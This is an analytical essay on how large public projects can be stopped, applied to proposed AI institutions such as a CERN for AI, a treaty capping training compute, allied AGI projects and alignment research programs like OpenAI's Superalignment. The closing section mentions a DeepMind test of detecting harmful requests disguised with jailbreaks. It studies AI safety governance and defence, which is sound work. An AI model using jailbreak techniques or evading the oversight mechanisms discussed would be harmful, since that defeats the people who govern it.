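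NASA's estimate for one rocket avoids this problem. SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 for about $390 million, including work on its smaller predecessor, and NASA calculated that developing the same rocket itself would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion. This is strong evidence that SpaceX worked more cheaply, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because SpaceX also had different contracts, managers and suppliers, and could draw on decades of NASA research. Comparing repeated and one-off spacecraft within NASA would be more informative.

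Some goals can't be reached by repeating small projects. Ansar and Flyvbjerg themselves note that a dam is useless when it is 90 percent complete, and that the Apollo program reached the Moon about eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal. Repetition can also multiply a mistake if the sponsor orders many copies before the first has run long enough to reveal its flaws, as Collingridge argued about power stations.

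### Rules for stopping

Three rules could make it easier for a sponsor to stop a project after learning halfway through that it is failing, when a better forecast no longer helps. There is less direct evidence about these rules than about forecasts and reviews.

The simplest measure is to let funding lapse unless the legislature renews it, so that supporters have to win a vote to continue the project instead of opponents having to win one to stop it. This has little effect if the people who decide on renewal also want the project. It also doesn't remove the soft budget constraint, because a sensible legislature will still renew the money whenever finishing is worth more than it costs.

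Funding that lapses unless renewed can also ruin a good project that has no value until it is complete. Suppose such a project costs 2 units a year for five years and is worth 15 when finished. After the first payment, its funding must be renewed four times, and each renewal may fail for political reasons unrelated to the project's prospects.

| Chance of each renewal | Chance of finishing | Average net result |
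|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +5.0 |
| 90% | 66% | +1.7 |
| 80% | 41% | −0.6 |

If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, the sponsor should never start. If legislators refused only when the remaining cost exceeded the remaining benefit, the votes would save money instead. A sponsor can reduce the damage by scheduling votes for when new information arrives, such as a test result, rather than every year.

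Another rule is to agree in advance on the price of leaving, through a break clause. In January 1968, canceling Concorde would have saved Britain £150 million, before paying any damages to France. If the treaty had set a fee of £100 million, ministers would have known that leaving would save £50 million, without having to guess what damages a court would award.

Ideally, the exit fee equals the loss that one partner's exit causes the other. Suppose one partner would save 3 by leaving and the other would lose 2. With a fee of 2, the first partner leaves and is still 1 better off, and the second is no worse off. If the second would lose 6, a fee of 6 keeps the first partner in, which is the better outcome because leaving would destroy more than it saved. The fee usually has to rise as each side spends more in reliance on the other. But full compensation gives a partner less reason to limit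 its own spending when the project starts to look doubtful.

Exit conditions also need a clear measure, such as a date, a cost ceiling or a minimum number of orders. The 1968 agreement on Concorde lacked such a measure. But the negotiators may not want a usable exit. A sponsor who seeks a foreign partner partly to make cancellation harder, as Aubrey Jones did, will prefer an exit fee too high for anyone to pay.

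The third rule is to have people who didn't make the original commitment decide whether to continue, since they have no past judgment to defend. The experiments suggest only a modest benefit. New leaders kept both the Shoreham nuclear plant and Concorde going because they inherited the debts and treaties along with the projects.

New decision makers know less about the project than the old managers and may depend on them for information, as the Cabinet depended on Geoffrey Rippon in 1970. They can also be biased toward quitting, since a new minister gets little credit for finishing a rival's project and little blame for canceling it. It is unclear whether judging them on their reasoning rather than their results would help, because the experiment that supported this failed to replicate.

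### Easy exit and the assurance partners need

All three rules make a commitment less certain, and other people's decisions may depend on that certainty. Engineers with good jobs may not leave them for a project that could end in a year. A supplier that has to build a special factory will ask for a higher price, or for payment in advance, if its customer can cancel. Advance payments then reduce what the customer would save by canceling.

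The problem is worst when partners depend on one another. Suppose two countries would each spend 10 on a joint project, and each would receive 16 if both finished but nothing if either left. A country sure of its own commitment should join only if the chance that the other will stay is at least 10 ÷ 16, or 62.5 percent. If both can leave freely and each puts the other's chance of staying at 50 percent, neither trusts the other enough to join, although both would gain from finishing.

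A priced exit can help with this. If a country that leaves has to pay the other 6, the remaining country loses 4 instead of 10. It should now join if the chance *q* that its partner stays satisfies

*16q + 6(1 − q) ≥ 10*

or *q* ≥ 40 percent. At 50 percent, both countries join. A break clause with a fee can therefore attract partners that a free exit would scare away, while leaving a way out if costs rise far enough. But the assurance depends on the fee actually being paid, and a government that can ignore the treaty can ignore the fee too.

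The countries can also change how binding the commitment is over time, for example by letting either side leave for a small fee after a survey or prototype, but charging a high fee once each has to build equipment that is useless without the other's. This works when the early stages reveal something about cost or feasibility before most of the money is spent. If the early stages reveal little, the countries have to commit to nearly the whole project on the first estimate, and each should work out what it would have to pay to finish if the project cost two or three times that much.

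## Proposed AI institutions and their nearest precedents

Most proposals for AI institutions explain at length how governments should start them but give few details about how they could stop them. Four proposals cover the main types: a European research laboratory, an American safety program, an alliance to build advanced AI, and a treaty to restrict it.

### Four proposals

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants the European Union to create a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, train its own large models, and develop applications and hardware. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) expect about €25 billion of its first €30–35 billion to go to data centers. They recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that EU law already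 allows, because negotiating a separate treaty could take years. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began operating ten months after it was proposed.

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed that the US government compel the leading AI companies to share safety protocols and collaborate on alignment research. The companies would train their riskiest models in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks. The original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, but Hammond thought "several billion dollars" could pay for models well beyond what companies could justify commercially.

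*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies build advanced AI jointly with private companies. The computing clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if past trends continued. Belfield models the proposal on the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and allies help fund in return for different levels of access. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for overruns and delays.

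The fourth proposal is a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A new international body would track AI chips, monitor how their owners use them, and help enforce a ban on some AI research.

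| | Cost | Who pays | Legal form | Review | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | EU, member governments, companies | EU Joint Undertaking | Quarterly reports to a board of member countries, plus outside audits | No terms yet; CERN's seven-year commitment is a possible model |
| Manhattan Project for AI safety | "Several billion dollars" | US government | Public-private venture under a civilian agency | No terms | No terms |
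| US-led allied project | Hundreds of billions of dollars | US, allies, companies | Public-private partnership | Before each new generation of chips | Allies may withdraw |
| Treaty to limit AI | No total | US and China at first | Treaty with a permanent technical body | Every three years | 12 months' notice and the loss of large chip clusters |

Governments have taken up parts of these ideas, but none has built any of the four proposed institutions. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council modeled on CERN. The Commission's later projects were smaller or more dispersed. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for several large computing centers called AI gigafactories. That November it launched a pilot institute to give scientists access to AI resources, with €107 million in funding, about a third of 1 percent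 of the think tank's figure.

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). That program was meant to reach human-level AI before anyone else, while Hammond's was meant to study the dangers. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. His order also invoked the Manhattan Project, but safety isn't the mission's main purpose either.

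No government has adopted the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Whether the goals need this scale

Supporters of the European laboratory argue that competitive AI requires a minimum scale of investment. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, count about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers, most of them from an older generation. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* adds that the best chips cost too much for any one European company or country, and that Europe has spread its money too thinly to produce competitive models.

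If Europe can compete only at the leaders' scale, however, the proposed laboratory is also too small. Its budget would be €10–12 billion a year, while Petropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. They reply that money is not everything, and cite the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources. But if DeepSeek could compete with a small budget, a smaller European program might too. The supporters' argument works only if the minimum budget needed to compete is above Europe's current spending but within reach of €30 billion. The minimum may fall in that range, but the comparison with Microsoft doesn't show where.

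The threshold probably also differs between the laboratory's tasks. Training a leading model takes a very large computing cluster, but much of the research on how models work can start with smaller ones. The blueprint already divides the work into programs, each with its own director and a panel of outside experts. Governments could therefore fund the research programs first and decide on the largest cluster later, unless the researchers they want would join only if the cluster were guaranteed.

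The legal scholar Kevin Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) gives the most detailed criticism of the CERN model, concluding that a CERN for AI is "unlikely to work in practice". A small group of European countries with similar values founded CERN at a time when governments were unusually willing to create international bodies. Its convention keeps it out of military work, and particle physics has little commercial value, so members could pool their resources without giving up much. Several closed their national physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for an AI laboratory, because they see AI as a source of wealth and military power.

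This objection is stronger against a worldwide laboratory than against the European one, whose first members would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Those countries have a long record of joint research. Belfield shares Frazier's concern about rivals and considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, so he prefers an alliance. But in his own comparison, the allied project scores best on safety and legitimacy and worst on feasibility, behind a private or purely national project.

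Frazier would rather copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts meet periodically to assess existing research. A panel like that has no threshold to reach and costs very little. International reports on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio already do something similar. But a panel can't train models and can only summarize research that others have paid for. It is also easy for funders to leave. About 25 countries fund the IPCC voluntarily, and Frazier warns that losing even one major donor can hurt it badly.

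### CERN and ITER

CERN and ITER, the two best-known science projects established by treaty, have had very different records. Each CERN member has two delegates and one vote on the council, which usually seeks consensus. Members pay according to national income, and none is guaranteed contracts in return. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its treaty in 2006. They contribute mostly by manufacturing parts of the reactor at home. This gives each member's industry experience with fusion technology, but one country's late or faulty component can delay the whole project.

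CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in the mid-1990s at a cost of about 2.6 billion Swiss francs. A review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million more, an overrun of 18 percent. The collider started in 2008 rather than 2005. ITER's members originally expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. Cost estimates now exceed €20 billion, and in 2024 the project's managers moved the start of research to 2034. The ITER figures are rough, because members pay for their own components in their own currencies and the estimates use prices from different years, but no plausible adjustment would bring ITER's overrun close to the collider's.

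Part of the explanation may be that CERN made a series of bets, while ITER made one. Belfield points out that CERN built a series of accelerators, each larger and more expensive than the last, and that members decided on each separately. CERN also reused an earlier machine's tunnel for the new collider. ITER's members had to commit to a reactor far larger than any before it, which will produce none of its main results until it is complete. Two projects are too few to establish the cause, though, and ITER also had less mature technology and more diverse members.

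CERN and ITER also have different rules for leaving. CERN's members commit to at least seven years and may then withdraw. Spain left in 1969, and the laboratory carried on without it until it returned in 1983. ITER's treaty bars members from leaving in the first ten years, bars the host from ever leaving, and requires any member that leaves to keep paying its share of construction. The United States had left an earlier phase of ITER in the late 1990s, when the reactor was only a design, and rejoined in 2003. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members kept Russia in the project. Russia was making components the reactor needed, so expelling it would have harmed the other members too.

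A national project can be easier to end. The US House of Representatives voted in 1992 to halt funding for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, and Congress canceled it a year later after spending about $2 billion. According to Frazier, its opponents could point out that CERN was planning a similar machine at nearly an eighth of the cost. American physicists could use CERN's machine instead, so the country lost less by stopping than it would have without an alternative.

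An AI laboratory could follow the precedent of either CERN or ITER. Data centers consist of many similar units, so the laboratory's members could buy them in stages, as CERN did with its accelerators. But each member may want a piece of the project, as in ITER. Juijn and colleagues propose one site for researchers and up to five for computing, and governments could easily choose the computing sites to satisfy members rather than to get cheap electricity.

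### What €30 billion might become

In the version of Flyvbjerg's database that he published with the journalist Dan Gardner, 18 percent of IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than 50 percent. Those projects went over by an average of 447 percent, so they cost 5.47 times their estimates. A €30 billion laboratory with that overrun would cost €164 billion. If the other 82 percent of projects exactly met their budgets, the average cost would be

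*0.82 × 30 + 0.18 × 164 ≈ €54 billion*

The €54 billion figure is not a reliable forecast, because reference class forecasting works only if the past projects resemble the new one, and most of these were far smaller. Even the largest estimate in Flyvbjerg's 2022 study of IT projects was about a fiftieth of the laboratory's budget. Most of the laboratory's money would also go toward data centers full of chips that the buyer could order at a known price. Software projects usually get into trouble because their parts don't work together or their users keep changing what they want, and ordering more of the same chip avoids much of that risk.

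A better approach is to split the budget, assuming that the €25 billion estimate for data centers is accurate and that only the other €5 billion has the overrun risk of an IT project.

| Part that behaves like an IT project | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 18 percent of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The whole €30 billion | €54 billion | €164 billion |
| The €5 billion outside the data centers | €34 billion | €52 billion |

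The choice of what to compare with IT projects changes the average by €20 billion, so it matters whether the data-center budget is reliable. There is little evidence on that. One warning sign is a Michigan campus for OpenAI and its partner Oracle. The companies involved announced it at $7 billion, but it later needed $16 billion in financing, 129 percent more.

That increase may not be an overrun, because the two figures may not cover the same work. Financing has to cover interest and reserves, which an announcement may leave out, and the first figure may not have included all the buildings or electrical equipment. Neither figure is likely to include most of the chips, because a fully equipped campus would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The campus is supposed to use more than a gigawatt of power, and Belfield estimates that a five-gigawatt cluster would need hundreds of billions.

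The case is still useful as a stress test. If €10 billion of the laboratory's data-center budget were for buildings and power and grew by the same proportion as the Michigan figure, that part would rise to about €23 billion. The total would then rise from €30 billion to €43 billion. One campus is far too small a sample to estimate how likely this is.

The wider program behind the Michigan campus, called Stargate, is even harder to use as a baseline. According to Juijn and colleagues, Stargate in 2024 was reportedly a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a single five-gigawatt supercomputer that would open between 2028 and 2030. Petropoulos and colleagues describe it as of January 2025 as a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The venture would invest $100 billion in American data centers, with more to come, but hadn't yet secured all the money. Because the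 partners had changed and the plan had grown from one site to several, comparing the two budgets would reveal little about the accuracy of either. But the change shows how quickly companies can revise a plan when they don't need the consent of a dozen governments.

A public laboratory with a fixed budget may also show no overrun, because it can buy less if prices rise. If each unit of computing power costs 25 percent more than expected, €25 billion will buy only 80 percent of the planned amount. The laboratory would have kept to its budget, but if the supporters are right about the threshold, it might have spent all the money and still be unable to train a competitive model.

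### Resale and obsolescence

AI chips last about four years, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. If half of the €25 billion were spent on chips, replacing them would cost about €3 billion a year. The first €30–35 billion would therefore only get the laboratory started. But unlike the builders of a tunnel, its sponsors would have a regular opportunity to stop, each time the chips needed replacing.

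Sponsors could also stop a project earlier, because other people can use its chips. Petropoulos and colleagues already plan to rent out spare capacity. Finishing a project means giving up what its chips would sell for today, so a high resale price can make stopping the better choice.

The chips' resale value would depend on why the project failed. If the members disagreed over who should run the laboratory, companies might pay well for its chips. If better chips had made the laboratory's obsolete, or demand for AI had collapsed, buyers would offer much less. Resale is therefore better protection against bad management than against a sudden change in technology. It also doesn't recover money spent on specialized buildings, power lines or salaries.

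Obsolescence is a serious risk for a laboratory that wants to keep up with the leading companies. Belfield estimates that each generation of models needs a cluster costing about ten times as much as the previous generation's. By those estimates, €30 billion would build a cluster for the GPT-6 generation, but for the next generation it would pay only for a training run on someone else's cluster. The figures in Hammond's 2023 proposal became outdated even faster. Several billion dollars would then have paid for training runs far beyond anything companies had attempted, but by Belfield's estimates it would now build a cluster for only the GPT-5 generation.

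Belfield notes that by the time governments agreed on a project, companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips. He suggests that the project's partners promise to buy the next generation before it is available. This would help them catch up, but they would have to commit before knowing how well the chips worked or whether the leading methods still needed them.

Fast progress is less of a problem if the goal doesn't depend on what competitors are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A laboratory that wanted to study models at that level could do so more cheaply each year. It might save money by waiting, but the research would come too late to help with models already in use.

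The same trend threatens the treaty. In the three years between review conferences, improvements at that rate would make training 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) more efficient. A developer who stayed just within the limit of 10²⁴ operations could then build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. To remain equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² operations.

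This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban large training runs and also some research into better methods. Their draft treaty also lets the head of the technical body tighten limits for thirty days in an emergency. The change lasts longer only if the United States and China both agree. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have countries meet at least once a year to consider new limits. At the same rate of progress, training would become only three times more efficient between meetings.

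### How hard each would be to leave

The Betuweroute, Concorde and Shoreham became hard to stop because planners ruled out alternatives early, leaving was expensive or legally risky, the projects were useless until finished, and other people came to depend on them. None of the AI proposals has all of these features at the start, but some would acquire more of them over time.

The European laboratory would be fairly easy to shrink, since its members could end one research program or stop buying chips without closing the rest. The greatest risk would come a few years in, when the initial three years of funding would run out and the first chips, which last about four years, would need replacing. By then the laboratory would have buildings and staff, and the regions with data centers would want to keep the jobs. Continuing might look cheaper than starting again, as it does to the funder in the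 soft budget model.

The blueprint includes a plan for changing how the laboratory is run as AI becomes more capable, with triggers agreed in advance. Members could apply the same method to the second purchase of chips, for example by first requiring certain research results or a minimum level of use by outside scientists. The triggers Petropoulos and colleagues describe only add oversight, and nothing in their plan would close the laboratory or let its funding lapse. This is a significant gap, because an organization with a permanent staff and many members can survive even if its work isn't useful.

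Hammond's project would in principle be the easiest to cancel, because Congress could stop funding it. But it would run a cloud platform that trains models for government agencies. Once agencies relied on that platform for daily work, they would have a reason to defend the whole project even if its safety research had failed. Budgeting for the platform and the safety research separately would make it possible to end one without the other.

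The allied project has the best plan for stopping early. It would begin with one cluster and one training run, and its members would then decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation. They would have much less freedom to stop in later stages. Belfield suggests that if the first stages go well, the partnership should bring in the remaining private and national projects and be sold the most advanced chips first, or even exclusively. Members would then have no comparable project to turn to if this one failed. Allies could still withdraw, but the clusters would be in the United States, so a country that left might lose its investment and its access to the models.

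Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a government project that apply equally well here. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to refuse the next training run, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The project would also have to halt if a model crossed certain danger thresholds, and leaders would keep the option of abandoning the attempt to build human-level AI quickly. These rules are more specific than most, and training runs are convenient places to stop because each is a separate decision with its own cost. But the board could still face the same pressure as officials in the Sentinel missile review, where the government had already decided it needed the weapon.

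The treaty is partly meant to be hard to leave. Each country gives up valuable technology only because the others do the same, so the agreement would be worth less to all of them if one could leave easily. The draft treaty therefore requires a departing country to hand over or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a country with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would lose about $3 billion in chips and have nothing to resell. The remaining members could also use force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

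Making the treaty this hard to leave could backfire, because a government that can't leave openly may stay in and break it in secret. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that countries are more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much. Finke recommends a notice period of four months instead of twelve, because the fastest large AI data center took about four months to build. Members would then have time to leave and respond if a country outside the treaty began catching up.

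It could also be hard to lift the restrictions once they were no longer needed. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change, so either could keep the limits in place. A country that was behind might prefer to keep them, even if most experts thought AI had become safe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the treaty, such as a long record of success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods work, but leave the details open.

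Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that specified this for the whole treaty. Leaving out exit terms altogether would be worse, as Britain learned with Concorde. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country usually can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause.

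A fixed end date would be easy to check, but it might arrive before AI was safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A condition based on safety would be closer to the treaty's purpose, but countries could argue for years about whether anyone had met it. Finke recommends combining the two, with limits that last for a fixed period while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. This would put off the hardest decision until people knew more about the risks. But the organization's staff would be writing conditions that might end their own jobs, so someone else should have the final say.

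## Large research programs and the record of alignment research

A research program can fail without anyone being sure that it has, because research has no agreed finishing point, whereas a tunnel is finished when trains can run through it. Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, had a clearer goal than most, which was to solve the core technical problem within four years. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), solving it would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. That standard is sensible, but it requires convincing researchers who don't agree about what the problem is.

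### Why failure is hard to see

Cost overruns are of little use for judging research programs, because when a problem is harder than expected, a program with a fixed budget produces fewer results instead of spending more. The rule for when to continue is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how much more work an unsolved problem will take.

The Manhattan Project is a common model for a crash program on alignment, but it did have something like an estimate. In the comments on *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out how much physicists already knew in 1942. Two quantities were still uncertain: how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and how quickly a plant could separate it from ordinary uranium. Once physicists had both, the schedule was a simple division:

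*years needed = uranium-235 required ÷ uranium-235 separated per year*

Early guesses about the amount varied by a factor of ten, which implied a timeline of anywhere from one to ten years, but the physicists knew which measurements would narrow the range. Nobody has an equation like this for alignment. The post's author thought there wasn't enough of a roadmap for such a project, and doubted that even 40 well-funded top scientists could solve the problem in a few years.

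Sponsors can count papers and citations, but *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* in Issues in Science and Technology warns that a fashionable paper can collect many citations before anyone realizes it leads to nothing useful. Experts can judge the work better, but a field's experts also receive its funding. The article recommends looking at what people outside the field can do with the research. For alignment, that could mean asking whether a method helps engineers catch or fix a misbehaving model.

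A practical test matters especially in interpretability, the branch of alignment research that tries to explain what happens inside a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's problems to a 2009 demonstration in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The apparent activity was due to chance. If a scan covers 10,000 spots and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false signal, about ten spots will falsely appear active. The paper reports that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random connections. Researchers can check for this with little extra effort by running each method on a random network as well as a trained one.

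### Public money and the choice of approach

A government could spend far more on alignment than private donors do. Some people who work on alignment worry that this spending would commit the field to the wrong approach, because researchers follow grants and tend to favor their own methods when they review other people's proposals. The usual reply is that some of the work is impossible on a small budget. OpenAI, for example, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

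Which side is right depends on whether each approach has a threshold. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. If a tenth of the budget is enough to try one, funding all ten gives a chance of

*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent*

that at least one succeeds, while putting everything into a single approach gives 10 percent. But if each approach needs the whole budget, dividing the money gives no chance at all, and the single bet is the better choice.

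Alignment research probably includes both kinds of work, as the proposed European laboratory would. Much interpretability research can start small, but testing whether a training method keeps the most capable models honest requires access to those models, and perhaps training several versions of one. A large program could therefore pay for shared computing power and let many groups compete to use it. Such a program would be cheaper to correct than one built around a single theory.

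### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project for funding of around €1 billion over ten years. The project was built around a single idea of its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within a decade. Many neuroscientists thought this was premature, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect or which details a simulation could leave out.

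The dispute became public in July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior, from their core plans. More than 150 researchers, later joined by hundreds more, signed an open letter to the Commission. They criticized the project's narrow focus and management, and threatened a boycott. In March 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced the three-person committee through which Markram and two colleagues had run it, and concentrated on brain atlases, software and computing services that other neuroscientists could use. It ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a whole human brain.

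The project failed to meet Markram's original goal but did much better against its revised goal, since it left behind a detailed atlas and a working research platform. A sponsor who can change a project's goal partway through can nearly always report some success, though changing the goal may still be the right decision.

The restructuring came within about 18 months of the project's start. The size of European neuroscience helped, because many critics didn't depend on the project for money. The Commission also paid in phases, so it still controlled most of the budget when the protest began. A government alignment program could copy the phased payments, but it might have fewer independent critics, because alignment research is a small enough field that one very large program could employ many of the people best qualified to object to it.

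### The doubling of the NIH budget

A program that supports many approaches can still do harm by growing too quickly. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion. It then kept the budget almost flat. Laboratories had used the new money to take on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who later needed grants and permanent jobs. According to Issues in Science and Technology, many spent years in low-paid temporary posts, and most never found a tenure-track position.

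Competition for grants can become harsher even if nobody cuts the budget. Suppose each grant costs 1 unit a year for four years. An agency with a steady budget of 100 units can award 25 new grants a year, because 25 old ones expire. Now suppose its budget grows by 20 units a year for five years.

| Year | Budget | Grants expiring | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 25 | 25 |
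| 1 to 4 | 120 to 180 | 25 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 45 | 65 |
| 6 | 200 | 45 | 45 |

In year 6 the agency has twice its original budget, but new awards fall by almost a third because the budget has stopped growing. Students who joined laboratories during the increase start applying for their own grants around this time.

Issues in Science and Technology reports that the success rate of NIH grant applications fell from 30 to 12 percent. NIH's own figures for research project grants show a smaller fall, to about 17 percent in 2013. Either would be a serious drop. The article adds that scarce money encourages applicants to propose safe projects, so a surge of funding could eventually make research more cautious. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure the effect. It also credits the doubling with paying for facilities that supported later work in genetics.

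The article reports research, done with a colleague, Ben Clark, on the history of US research budgets. It found that agencies' budgets tend to return to their long-term growth after a sudden increase. The article suggests that funders who increase spending should sustain the higher level for at least a decade, or the young researchers they attract will be stranded. This conflicts with the case for keeping large commitments easy to stop. A funder that wants to be able to cancel an alignment program after three years could limit the harm by hiring experienced people on fixed terms and training fewer students.

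### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years, but the team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. The team had a much smaller allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

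OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 was also too vague to enforce. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last year.

| Interpretation | First year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 20 |
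| 1 percent for three years, then 17 percent | 1 | 20 |

Under the last interpretation, a team that had received 1 percent of the computing power could still have been on schedule when OpenAI dissolved it. The promise also had a fixed baseline, so if the company's computing power had quadrupled, even the most generous interpretation would have given the team only 5 percent of the new total.

No research result explains why the team ended. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one with some success. But the previous month its co-leader Ilya Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and the team lost its most influential advocate. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power then got worse, although another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

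Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted safety work to focus more on testing models under development. That change of priorities was defensible, but OpenAI made it with more than three years left on its original promise.

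The closure may have done less harm than it seems to have. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. They might have more influence there over the models the company trains, but they would have to compete for resources with colleagues developing products. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work. Researchers' knowledge remains useful to a new employer, so ending a research program early can waste less than abandoning a half-built tunnel.

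OpenAI's later reorganizations show how hard it is to count closures. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* concerns a seven-person team whose job was to promote the company's mission, so despite its name, the team doesn't belong on a list of abandoned research programs. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

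### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit whose researchers later drafted a treaty to restrict AI, ended its main research effort because its leaders lost confidence in the work. The effort began in 2017 with new lines of research meant to make advanced AI easier to understand and direct. MIRI kept most of the results private, partly because it feared they could help others build dangerous systems.

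In December 2020 MIRI announced that the effort had largely failed. MIRI's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the research to make it their main focus. In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI had not promised a particular result by a set date, so its leaders relied on their own judgment when they decided to stop after about three years. They admitted failure more plainly than most organizations do, but because the research was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas had failed or MIRI had given up too soon.

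### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal activity at each step is a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hoped that each nonzero entry would stand for one concept, such as a city or an insult, so that the autoencoder would show which concepts the model was using. Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in the method and in 2024 released a large public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope.

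In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's test of whether the investment was producing useful results. They reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious safety problems, the tools should already make something new possible. They chose the practical task of detecting users who wanted help with something harmful, including users who disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks.

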